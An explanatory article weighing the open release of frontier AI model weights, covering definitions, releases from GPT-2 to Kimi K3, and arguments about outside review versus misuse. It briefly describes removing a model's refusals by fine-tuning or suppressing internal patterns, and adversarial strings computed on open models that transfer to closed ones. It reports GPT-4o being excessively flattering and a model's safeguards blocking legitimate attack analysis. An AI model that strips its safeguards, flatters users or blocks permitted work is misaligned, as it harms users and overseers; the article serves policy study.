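# Open release of frontier AI models: collective review and the risk of misuse

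## What open release of an AI model means

Open release of an AI model means putting the model's weights on the internet for anyone to download. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and a fairly small amount of code can run the model on their own machines without asking the developer. By contrast, the developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude keep the weights, and users send their questions over the internet to servers that the developers control. *AI openness*, an OECD briefing for governments, reports that more than half of the general-purpose models on the market in 2025 had downloadable weights.

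People have disputed open release since 2019. The dispute matters most for frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability available at the time, because they are the most useful both for people who want to study them and for people who want to do harm with them.

### Weights, code and data

To build a language model, a developer first gathers an enormous amount of training data, mostly text. The training code then runs through the text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the actual next word, and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. After a very large number of adjustments, the developer stops training and saves the weights. A separate program, the inference code, loads the weights and uses them to answer questions.

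The weights are by far the largest part of what a user needs to run a model. When the Beijing company Moonshot AI published its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, the files held 2.8 trillion parameters and took up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, gives a few lines of instructions for loading the model into free software that people already use for many other models. A reader could not tell from those lines what K3 knows or which requests it refuses.

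"Releasing the code" is a loose name for openly releasing a model. Programmers write the source code of an ordinary program, and a patient reader can work out from it what the program does. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand, and nobody can read them in that way. A developer that published all of its inference code but kept the weights would give away very little.

In 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI. Under it, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make modification possible, the developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most releases fall well short of this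 because they are open-weight, which means only that anyone can download the weights. The table follows the Open Source Initiative's comparison of open-source AI and open-weight releases, with a row added for inference code.

| Component | What it does | Usual open-weight release | Open-source AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned | Published | Published |
| Inference code | Runs the model | Usually published | Published |
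| Training code | Produced the weights | Withheld | Published |
| Training data | Supplied the examples | Withheld, or described in part | Published where the law allows, otherwise described in full |

Some critics think even the stricter standard is too lax. The security technologist Bruce Schneier's *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* objects that it lets developers keep their training data secret, even though that data is the source code of a neural network. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a page of questions and answers, responds that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its data, and that requiring all the data would exclude open-source AI from fields such as medicine, where the law forbids sharing it. When volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed,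 while Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and X's Grok failed because of missing components or their licences.

How much the missing parts matter depends on what someone wants to do with the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that access to the training data may help a reviewer explain a model's outputs, and that replicating the model requires nearly all of its components. Someone who only wants to use or alter the model can manage with the weights. Leaving out the other components, as the usual release does, therefore hinders reviewers but does little to hinder misuse.

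The terms "open source" and "open weight" are still used inconsistently in public. Moonshot had promised an open-source licence for K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 model weights under custom licence*, but then wrote its own with extra conditions. Willison credited the company with calling K3 "open weight" in its own materials. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* still described Kimi as both open-weight and open-source.

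### What a person can do with the weights

A closed model's weights stay with its developer. Everyone else has only hosted access, which means they use the model on someone else's servers, through a website or an API (a channel by which one program sends requests to another). With an open model, users can download the weights themselves, typically from Hugging Face, the repository where most developers post them.

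People who download an open-weight model can run it privately. Their questions and the model's answers never leave their own hardware, so a hospital can use the model on patient records that it may not send to an outside company, and a criminal can use it unobserved. K3 is far too large for an ordinary PC and needs a server with many processors, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Other open-weight models are far smaller. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were about 400 times as large as others. Because large models need so much hardware, many people who use them rent access. On the day the K3 weights came out, Willison counted seven providers already selling access through a single marketplace, OpenRouter. These providers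 can keep logs and close accounts, but their customers can switch providers or buy the hardware and run the model themselves.

Open release also lets researchers study a model's internal workings. Hosted access generally shows a user only the text that goes in and the text that comes out. A researcher who has the weights on their own machine can record the numbers the model computes at each stage in between, change some of them, and see how this affects the answer. The researcher can repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model, because nobody else can replace that copy with a newer version.

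Users can also fine-tune an open model, which means training the finished model further. They collect examples of the behaviour they want, train the model on them, and save the adjusted weights. This takes a small fraction of the computing power used in the original training, because the model already has its general abilities. A firm might fine-tune a model on its own contracts. According to OpenAI, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned its GPT-2 model in 2019 on four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and showed that the resulting models could write propaganda for each. Some developers also sell fine-tuning of closed models, but the work happens on the developers' servers, where they can inspect the examples and refuse the customer.

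Finally, the downloader can pass the model on, altered or not. The K3 licence allows anyone to copy, modify, distribute and sell it. A hosting business must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot if its corporate group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, and very large commercial products must display the model's name. Apart from these commercial terms and a general duty to obey the law, the licence puts no limit on what a user may do with the model.

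### What the developer gives up

Developers add safeguards to their models to guard against harmful use. Some are built in through further training, which teaches the model to refuse certain requests. The model's host provides others, such as filters on its servers that screen questions and answers, or staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Only the trained-in safeguards are included when the weights are released, and users can weaken them by fine-tuning the model, sometimes unintentionally.

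With a closed model, every request passes through machines that the developer controls or has approved. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. According to CBS News, the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A developer cannot take any of these steps when its model runs on a stranger's computer, because it does not see the requests and has no account to close.

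The publisher of an open-weight model also cannot force users to update. If a company that hosts its own model discovers that a certain phrasing gets past its safeguards, it can change the filter or replace the model, and every user has the new version the next time they log in. The publisher of an open-weight model can only post a corrected version and ask people to switch, and those who want to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

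The developer also cannot recall the model. Hugging Face could take down its page, and commercial hosts could stop offering it, but copies on private disks would remain and their owners could upload them elsewhere. CSET concluded that a model, once opened, "cannot later be closed or effectively contained." A licence gives the developer only weak control over how the model is used. Özcan and colleagues cite the allegation that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

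How much this permanence matters depends on the model. GPT-2's weights have been public since 2019, and hardly anyone would now bother to withdraw them. But a developer has to judge the danger before release, when it knows least about what other people will be able to do with the weights.

### Releases from GPT-2 to Kimi K3

OpenAI released GPT-2, a model that generates text, in four sizes during 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between stages left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and in November it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. GPT-2 showed that a developer could release a model in stages, but the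 replications showed that OpenAI could do little to limit access to the technology by delaying its own release.

In February 2023 Meta gave its language model LLaMA to approved researchers and government organisations. Fortune (2023) reported that someone leaked it to the message board 4chan within weeks, after which anyone could download it. In June the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to ask how Meta had assessed the risk. They warned, in a passage quoted in MediaPost's *Senators Question Meta Over 'Unrestrained' AI Release*, that such models "will always be available to bad actors" once they are public. The leak showed that giving weights only to selected recipients is not a safe compromise between open and closed release, because one careless or disloyal recipient can make the weights public.

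In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model trained to reason through problems at length. Özcan and colleagues judged it comparable to a closed model that OpenAI had announced at about the same time. R1 weakened the assumption that open-weight models would stay well behind the frontier, and it meant American companies and regulators could no longer decide by themselves which models the public could download.

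After years of keeping its main language models closed, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a family of open-weight models, in August 2025. It had first tested how harmful a determined user could make them. With that release, one of the best-known sellers of closed models accepted that some capable models could be made available to everyone, and debate shifted towards which models to release and on what evidence.

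Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Willison (2026) reported in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that it led the open-weight models on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with a score of 51. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reported that the best closed models scored 56 and 55, and that Z.ai had not disclosed the training data or the methods specific to GLM-5.2. Days before the release, the US government had restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to American citizens, and Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5. The timing gave supporters of open weights a new argument, that a government can cut people off from a hosted model overnight but not from one they have already downloaded.

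Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, after about two weeks of offering only hosted access. K3 scored close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks, but The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reported that it trailed them badly in an independent British test of cyber skills. Anthropic and US officials accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. The Decoder thought the uneven scores could be a sign of distillation, but they are weak evidence on their own, since a model may be weak in one field simply because its developer trained it less there. If the accusation is right, K3 changed the argument about open release by showing that part of a private model's ability can reach the public through the answers its developer sells.

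A developer that publishes a model's weights makes them available both to people who would find and repair the model's faults and to people who would use the model to do harm. The developer cannot exclude the second group or later take the weights back.

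## The case for release: more reviewers, and independent ones

Most supporters of open release accept that a developer loses control of a model when it publishes the weights. They think the loss is worth it because far more people can then examine the model, many of them independent of the developer. The idea comes from software, where programmers argued about it long before anyone worried about language models.

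### Raymond's claim about software

Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997) compared two ways of writing software. In the "cathedral", a small group works in private and releases a version only when it believes it has removed the bugs. In the "bazaar", which Raymond had seen in the development of the Linux operating system, programmers publish their source code early and often, and anyone can report a bug or submit a fix. He summed up the bazaar's advantage in a sentence that programmers still quote: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." He meant that if enough people test and work on a program, someone will soon identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to someone.

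Raymond explained why this should work. Adding programmers to a project tends to slow it down, because they all have to talk to one another. Among N people there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten people and 19,900 for 200. But people who hunt for bugs hardly need to talk to one another, since they can each report to a small core of developers. They also use the program in different ways and know different techniques, so a bug that baffles one of them may be easy for another. Finally, they can read the source code, which lets them report which line looks wrong instead of only that the program crashed.

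Linus Torvalds, who started Linux, corrected him, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the person who understands it, and that finding it is harder.

Raymond's own evidence was fairly thin. He pointed to the reliability of Linux and to the excellent bug reports he received when he ran his mail program, fetchmail, in the same style. He had no similar closed project to compare with either.

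### The open letter of July 2026

The most prominent statement of Raymond's argument in AI policy was an open letter that a group of American technology companies and their allies released on 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3. They were responding to a ban on Chinese open-weight models that the US government was reportedly considering, according to Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, took the letter to be an attempt to prevent any limits on open weights. The launch version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. By 3 August the list in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) had grown to more than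 270, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI but not Anthropic.

Much of the letter is about the economy. The signatories want cheaper access to AI, more competition and more control for customers over their own data. On safety, they argue that a broad community of researchers can examine open-weight models, find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards, while closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect." They cite open-source software as proof that transparency can be more secure than secrecy. They concede that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask the government to avoid premature restrictions, widen researchers' access to computing power, and not treat every use of distillation as theft. The letter does not commit any signatory to publishing a model.

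The main signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that open-weight models broaden demand for the chips beyond a handful of leading developers. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big Nvidia customers, are trying to depend on it less, so people who run open models could eventually become its main market. Microsoft and Amazon rent out servers where customers can run such models. Meta and Mistral have published weights themselves. Replit sells services built on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini that Chinese models could put some welcome pressure on prices.

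OpenAI is a less obvious signatory, since it earns most of its money from closed models. Forlini guesses that it fears government control over which models a company may offer. Anthropic has an interest in opposing open release because it sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop.

This doesn't make the letter's argument wrong, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less to gain, and two publications provide some. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, finds that open weights let more people study a model, evaluate it and test it for vulnerabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts easier safety research as a benefit of open weights.

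The experts wrote, though, that the benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, a condition that tends to be left out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites the same report for the view that the benefits may outweigh the risk but omits the condition, even though its subject is frontier models. The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

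The comparison with software is also weak in one respect. Raymond's reviewers were effective largely because they could read the code and point to the faulty line, which nobody can do with a model's weights. Most people who review a model are like Raymond's ordinary user, who runs the program and reports what went wrong. The case for releasing models therefore has to rest more on how many reviewers there are, how they differ, and what they can do with a model besides read it.

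### The number and variety of reviewers

A little arithmetic shows how much numbers can do. Suppose each reviewer has a probability p of finding a particular flaw. The probability that one reviewer misses it is 1 − p, and the probability that n reviewers all miss it, if they work independently, is (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them finds it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.02, any one reviewer has a 2% chance of finding the flaw, ten reviewers have an 18% chance between them, and 200 have a 98% chance. This illustrates Raymond's claim that a large group is very likely to find a flaw even when each member is unlikely to.

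The result changes if some flaws are invisible to everyone in the crowd, perhaps because they appear only in a language that none of them speaks. If 30% of flaws are of this kind, the crowd can find at most 70%, however large it grows.

| Reviewers (p = 0.02) | Chance of finding a flaw if all flaws are visible | Chance if 30% of flaws are invisible to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 13% |
| 50 | 64% | 45% |
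| 200 | 98% | 69% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 70% |

Once there are 200 reviewers, more of the same kind add almost nothing. Ten more would raise the 69% by about 0.2 percentage points. Ten people who could see the hidden flaws, each with the same 2% chance, would raise it by about 5.5 points. Raymond made the same point when he attributed the success of open projects to the variety of their testers, each of whom had a slightly different set of tools.

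A single team can miss problems in an AI model that fall outside its knowledge. A safety team that works in English and Chinese is unlikely to notice that its model gives dangerous medical advice in Amharic, and a team of programmers may miss a subtle error in a legal document. Teams also differ in their threat models, meaning their assumptions about who might attack or abuse a system and how. A women's refuge would worry about a violent husband using the model to track his wife, a risk that a team thinking about terrorists may never consider. Tse and colleagues expect open weights to bring in civil society groups, regulators and developers of products built on the model, and to make it easier to adapt models to languages and regions that the original developer neglects.

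Two assumptions in the formula are questionable. One is that reviewers work independently. If the 200 reviewers are 20 teams of ten, and everyone in a team runs the same tests, there are in effect only 20 reviewers, and the chance of finding a visible flaw drops from 98% to 33%. Reviewers of AI models often share tests because public benchmarks are convenient.

The other assumption is that p stays fixed. A specialist with plenty of time and full access to the model might have a 20% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 2% for a casual outsider. Eighteen such specialists would match the 200 outsiders, and a rich developer can hire that many. Raymond thought that many people searching at once would do better on really complicated bugs than a few much more skilled people, but he was writing about operating systems, and the formula can favour either side depending on the numbers put into it.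 The number of reviewers is therefore the part of the case for release that a closed developer can answer most easily.

The value of open release also depends on who actually reviews the models. Tse and colleagues note that criminals need substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune the largest open-weight models, and the same is true of a university in Addis Ababa. The university can rent hosted access to K3 and test the model's answers in Amharic, but it could do the same with a closed model if the developer serves its country. The signatories of the July letter seem to recognise the problem, since they ask for public help with computing power for researchers.

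### Speed

Raymond also expected open projects to deal with bugs faster. Several trails usually lead from a symptom back to its cause, and some are much easier to follow than others. One person trying them in turn may start with a hard one. If many people search at the same time, somebody will probably find the easy trail early, and the rest can stop.

Something similar should happen after the release of an AI model. A developer's own testing is limited by its launch date and by how much its staff can test at a time. When the weights are public, anyone with the hardware can start testing on the first day, without applying for permission or waiting for others to finish.

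In the early days of Linux, Torvalds sometimes released more than one new version in a day, so testers got each fix almost at once and could look for the next problem. The developer of an AI model, by contrast, has to train the model further, test it again and hope that users switch to the new version. Someone who does not want to wait can fine-tune a private copy, but this repairs only that copy. The argument from speed therefore supports the claim that outsiders will find faults quickly much more strongly than the claim that users will soon be rid of them.

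### Independence from the developer

A company that sells a model gains from a finding that the model is safe. It also decides what to test, when to stop testing and which results to publish. Even if its employees are honest, they face pressure from colleagues who want to launch the model and investors who expect a launch.

Outsiders with hosted access are only partly free of this pressure, because the developer can watch their tests and close their accounts. People who have the weights can test the model without the developer knowing they exist. Tse and colleagues say one benefit of openness is that outsiders can look for discrepancies between a developer's claims and its model's behaviour. Z.ai put its name to this view, which is notable because outsiders would be checking its claims too.

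Reviewers' independence is a better argument for release than their number. A closed developer could employ a thousand excellent testers, but it would still be evaluating its own model.

A reviewer who is independent of the developer can still be biased. A competitor could publish an unfair test of K3, and so could a government that wants to keep Chinese models out. Because the weights are open, a third party can run the same test on the same files and see whether it gets the same result.

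### What researchers can do only with the weights

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour by the calculations inside it, depends most clearly on the weights. To find out why a model refuses to answer questions about poisons, for example, a team can record the model's internal numbers on many questions it refuses and many it answers, and look for a pattern that accompanies refusal. The team then suppresses that pattern and asks the refused questions again. If the model answers them, the pattern was part of the cause of the refusals.

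Access to the weights also allows harder tests. A tester can calculate which changes to a question would push the model towards a forbidden answer, while a user of a hosted service would have to guess. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026) credits this access with stronger attacks by safety researchers and more thorough interpretation. It also notes that people can use the same access to change a model so that it no longer refuses any request. The poison experiment above is an example, since a criminal could keep the altered copy.

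Exact replication needs a fixed version of the model, which a hosted service may not keep. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. This was good for users, but anyone who later wanted to study what had gone wrong would have needed OpenAI to supply the withdrawn version. The episode also counts against the strongest claims for open weights, because outsiders found this fault in a closed model just by using it.

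Tse and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who have only the weights can replicate tests of the finished model, but not its training. If they suspect that a fault came from the training data, they can rarely check.

Several findings of 2025 came from research of this kind. One group of studies tested whether developers can keep a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. Casper and colleagues report that O'Brien and colleagues, and separately Chen and colleagues, greatly reduced what models knew about topics relevant to biological weapons this way. A harder question is whether fine-tuning could restore that knowledge, which researchers can test on a copy of the model. The results so far suggest that the protection is fairly durable when developers remove an entire field of science, but not when they remove toxic language or a narrow scientific topic.

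In other experiments, including 2025 work by Hofstätter and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, researchers modified finished models, and some that had been relatively safe as released then showed harmful behaviour and abilities. A reviewer who only asks questions of the unmodified model could therefore judge it safer than it is. This matters to closed developers too, because someone could steal and modify their weights.

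Casper and colleagues give the release of DeepSeek's R1 as their example of how open weights enable independent safety research on nearly the most capable models. They cite work by the company Goodfire and by Zhou and colleagues.

These cases support the release of frontier models to different degrees. The researchers who filtered training data needed a model they could train from scratch, and a small one was enough. Some of the experiments that modified finished models used fine-tuning services that closed developers sell. R1 is the most relevant case. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* puts the cost of training an advanced model at up to billions of dollars, which most universities and even most governments cannot afford. Outsiders who want to experiment on the inside of such a model therefore need someone else to provide one.

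Open release can also benefit people who use closed models. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices that others worked out on open-weight models.

### Dependence on a few providers

Some supporters of release care less about review than about who controls the technology. The signatories of the July letter warn that a small number of closed models creates single points of failure, parts whose breakdown also brings down everything that relies on them. An intruder might break into the one company that hosts a model, or the company might withdraw it. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, after the US government restricted it, customers who had done nothing wrong lost access. A closed model can also be running but unavailable for a particular task. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft,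 Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse an attack on its systems with Fable 5 in July, but the model's safeguards got in the way, so it used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead.

Open weights are a good safeguard against a provider withdrawing a model or refusing a legitimate user, but a weaker one against hidden faults. Tse and colleagues warn that when many products are built on a few open models, those products inherit the same biases and vulnerabilities and may all fail together. The host of a closed model, by contrast, can repair it for everyone at once. Using a wider variety of models would help against shared faults, but publishing weights leads to that variety only if people train new models or substantially change the old ones.

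A broader argument for open release is that it limits the concentration of power. On 22 July more than 200 startups, writing as the Little Tech Association, told the US government that restrictions on foreign models could create a monopoly among the AI giants, The Indian Express reported. They feared high prices and losing any chance to compete. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries more about the state. It argues that open models guard against top-down control, because a government can more easily interfere with information and services when everyone has to go through a few companies. Tse and colleagues argue that without open weights, people in poorer countries would have little say in how AI develops and would depend on the goodwill of companies abroad.

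People who already have the weights can keep using a model after its developer raises prices, changes the terms or gives in to a government. But they depend on the developer for the next model, which it can keep private. Google and OpenAI signed a letter praising open weights while continuing to sell closed models.

Open release may also move power to a different company. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps* quotes Nvidia's chief executive saying that the freedom to build with AI should not be "limited to a handful of companies." It also notes that Nvidia now owns Hugging Face. A business that leaves Anthropic for an open-weight model may well download it from this Nvidia subsidiary and run it on Nvidia hardware.

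## The case against release: recipients with other aims

Anyone can download a model's weights once they are released, so if a university in Addis Ababa can get K3's weights, a fraudster can too. People who argue against releasing the most capable models usually accept that open weights attract more reviewers. They object that a developer cannot turn away people with other aims, and that if a model is dangerous enough, the harm done by a few of those people could outweigh the benefit of all the reviewers' work.

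Hardly anyone applies this argument to every model. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that openness had so far brought substantial net benefits and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. They expected some later models to be too dangerous to release, at least at first, because a release is permanent and users can remove the safeguards. They tentatively thought that releasing such models would help attackers more than defenders, the reverse of the usual pattern in software.

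They also noticed that safety updates, unlike most software updates, usually remove an ability from the model, so even users who mean no harm may prefer the old version.

Open models can also be used to attack closed ones. Seger and colleagues describe researchers who used two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to compute strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude.

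### Who the other recipients are

Criminals are the most obvious recipients with other aims. Seger and colleagues list scams, targeted phishing emails and malware among the likely uses, and cite a report that scammers stole 35 million dollars from a Japanese firm by cloning an executive's voice. They add that criminals can misuse closed models too. Open weights suit criminals because nobody logs their requests or closes their accounts. It is also hard to build a model that is useless to criminals, because fraudsters and charities both want help writing persuasive letters.

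Hostile states have more money and more skilled staff than any gang. Some could train a good model themselves, so a free one mainly saves them time and computing power. Countries disagree about which states are hostile, and the Pentagon can download K3 as easily as anyone in Beijing can download Llama.

Rival firms want the model so they can compete with the company that made it. This is normally legal, and their customers may welcome it.

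The largest group is probably ordinary users who gain by harming someone else. A teenager might make a fake nude picture of a classmate, or a shopkeeper might post hundreds of fake reviews of the shop next door. Few of them would consider themselves criminals. In early 2024, when fake explicit images of Taylor Swift were spreading online, Vox pointed out that a developer that releases an image generator's weights cannot filter people's requests. Each of these acts does far less damage than a terrorist attack, but there could be a great many of them, with no single dramatic event that people could blame on the release.

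### Llama and China's military researchers

ChatBIT, a chatbot that six Chinese researchers described in a June 2024 paper, is the best-known example of a use that a developer forbade but could not stop. According to a Reuters report in The Japan Times (2024), the researchers came from three institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the People's Liberation Army's leading research body. They adapted a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 to gather and process intelligence and to inform operational decisions. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* noted that Meta's licence terms explicitly ruled out such uses. Meta rejected the allegation of military applications, according to Mobile World Live.

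Meta could object, but a licence restrains only people who care about breaking it or whom the developer can take to court. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, made the same point about the military clause in Llama 3's terms, which Meta also struggles to enforce after releasing the model.

The episode is strong evidence that licences do not bind determined users, but much weaker evidence of damage. Reuters worked from academic papers, which show that researchers built a tool but not that any military unit relied on it. The model was also small, and K3 has about 200 times as many parameters.

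It is also doubtful that China's military would have lost much if Meta had kept Llama closed. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters that he did not see how anyone could keep China out, because its best scientists collaborate so much with American ones (quoted in Pakistan Today). Two years later Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military-linked researchers had trained their own systems on the outputs of closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Military Times' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) describes one intelligence and cyber-warfare unit whose researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run entirely inside military networks. With open weights they could have skipped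 these steps, so keeping the model closed made their work slower and more awkward but did not prevent it.

By 2026 the Chinese military also had good Chinese models to use. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises a US congressional report, which found that the military uses DeepSeek and Qwen in cyber training. The congressional report also cites procurement records in which the military sought servers able to run such models for a command system. An American developer that withholds a model of similar quality today denies the Chinese military very little, though withholding a clearly better one would deny it more.

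### The developer's interests and everyone else's

A use can harm the developer without harming society. Seger and colleagues note that Llama 2's licence barred companies with more than 700 million monthly users from using the model commercially, and barred anyone from training other language models on the model's outputs. Those clauses protected Meta from competitors. A company that broke them would have hurt Meta, but might have given the public a cheaper or better product. The licence also banned military use, and that ban was meant to protect other people.

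Harm can also fall entirely on outsiders. A fake explicit image embarrasses the developer at most, but the person depicted has to live with it. The developer may even profit from the release, because outsiders improve the model for free and the company gains a reputation for openness. A developer deciding alone may therefore make the mistake of withholding a harmless model because a rival would benefit, or of releasing a dangerous one because the harm would fall on strangers.

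Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Vox that legislation should make the developers of open models partly liable for the harm their models cause, although he opposed a severe crackdown. Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, was more sceptical. She said that if someone beats a person with a baseball bat, the attacker goes to jail and the maker of the bat is not liable. But she thought that AI might soon be more like nuclear weapons, which no civilian may own. Much of the disagreement about release is about how dangerous a particular model is.

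Rival firms raise a more complicated problem, because society may suffer even if they all obey the law. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what would happen if developers freely shared their code and scientific ideas. He expected mostly good effects in the near term, but worried about the last stages of a race to build AI more capable than people. If making such a system safe takes six months after everything else works, a developer with a year's lead can stop and do the work. But if openness has given its rivals the same algorithms, stopping may let a less careful developer take the lead. Adopting a safety measure that makes the system slower carries the same risk. The more developers there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

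Bostrom also saw real benefits in openness. It makes a small group less likely to capture all the gains from AI. Outsiders may also contribute more to safety than to performance, because developers can more easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He wanted developers to share safety techniques in any case. He called his whole analysis tentative, but thought a closer race would probably raise the risk of a catastrophe.

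This argument applies less directly to weights than to ideas. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, says that early critics of openness feared that anyone with the right algorithm could become a frontier developer. It argues that people who download weights, by contrast, can use the model but not improve on it. That is slightly too strong, since they can fine-tune the model for particular tasks or use its answers to train another one. But K3's weights alone would not be enough to build its successor. That would also take the computing power to train it and any methods that Moonshot used but did not publish.

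### Anthropic's statement of July 2026

Anthropic was the most prominent company that declined to sign the July letter in support of open weights, and critics accused it of wanting them banned. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good." He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control.

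He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He worried, for example, that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even if all went well. He wanted tests to settle such questions before a release.

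He worried most that an authoritarian government would build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military superiority or to repress its own people. A ban on open weights would not prevent this, because such a government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and secret police. His second worry was misuse by others, along with models whose own aims turn out to be faulty. He thought open weights might carry a higher risk here, since safeguards are hard to apply, use is hard to monitor, and the developer cannot withdraw the model. But he saw no point in forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to launch an attack. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models,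 open or closed.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in limiting open release, since a free model of similar quality puts pressure on the prices of its closed ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to defend its business. Amodei acknowledged that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. Two of the measures he does support would also help Anthropic commercially. Chip controls slow its Chinese competitors, and action against distillation would make its models' abilities harder to copy. Mandatory testing, which he also supports, favors Anthropic less because Claude would have to pass too.

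Astral Codex Ten found the statement ambiguous for another reason. According to the post, the industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Praise for harmless open models will then have little bearing on the models people are arguing over.

### The arithmetic of the worst recipient

The formula that gave the chance of at least one reviewer finding a flaw also gives the chance of at least one user doing grave harm. Let p be the probability that a given user is both willing and able to do it. If p is one in a million and a million people download the model, the chance that at least one of them is such a person is

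1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

On average, one user in a million is dangerous, but any particular million has a 37% chance of containing none and a 26% chance of containing two or more. With three million downloads, the chance of at least one dangerous user rises to 95%.

Critics of release are not reassured by the honesty of the typical user, because one dangerous user could cause harm that outweighs everyone else's benefit. Suppose that a million people use a model, that each gains 1,000 dollars' worth of benefit, and that one of them can be expected to be dangerous. If that user would cause more than the total benefit of a billion dollars in damage, the release does more harm than good on average, even though 999,999 people used the model well. The benefits would far exceed the harm if the worst that a user could do were to steal a few thousand dollars.

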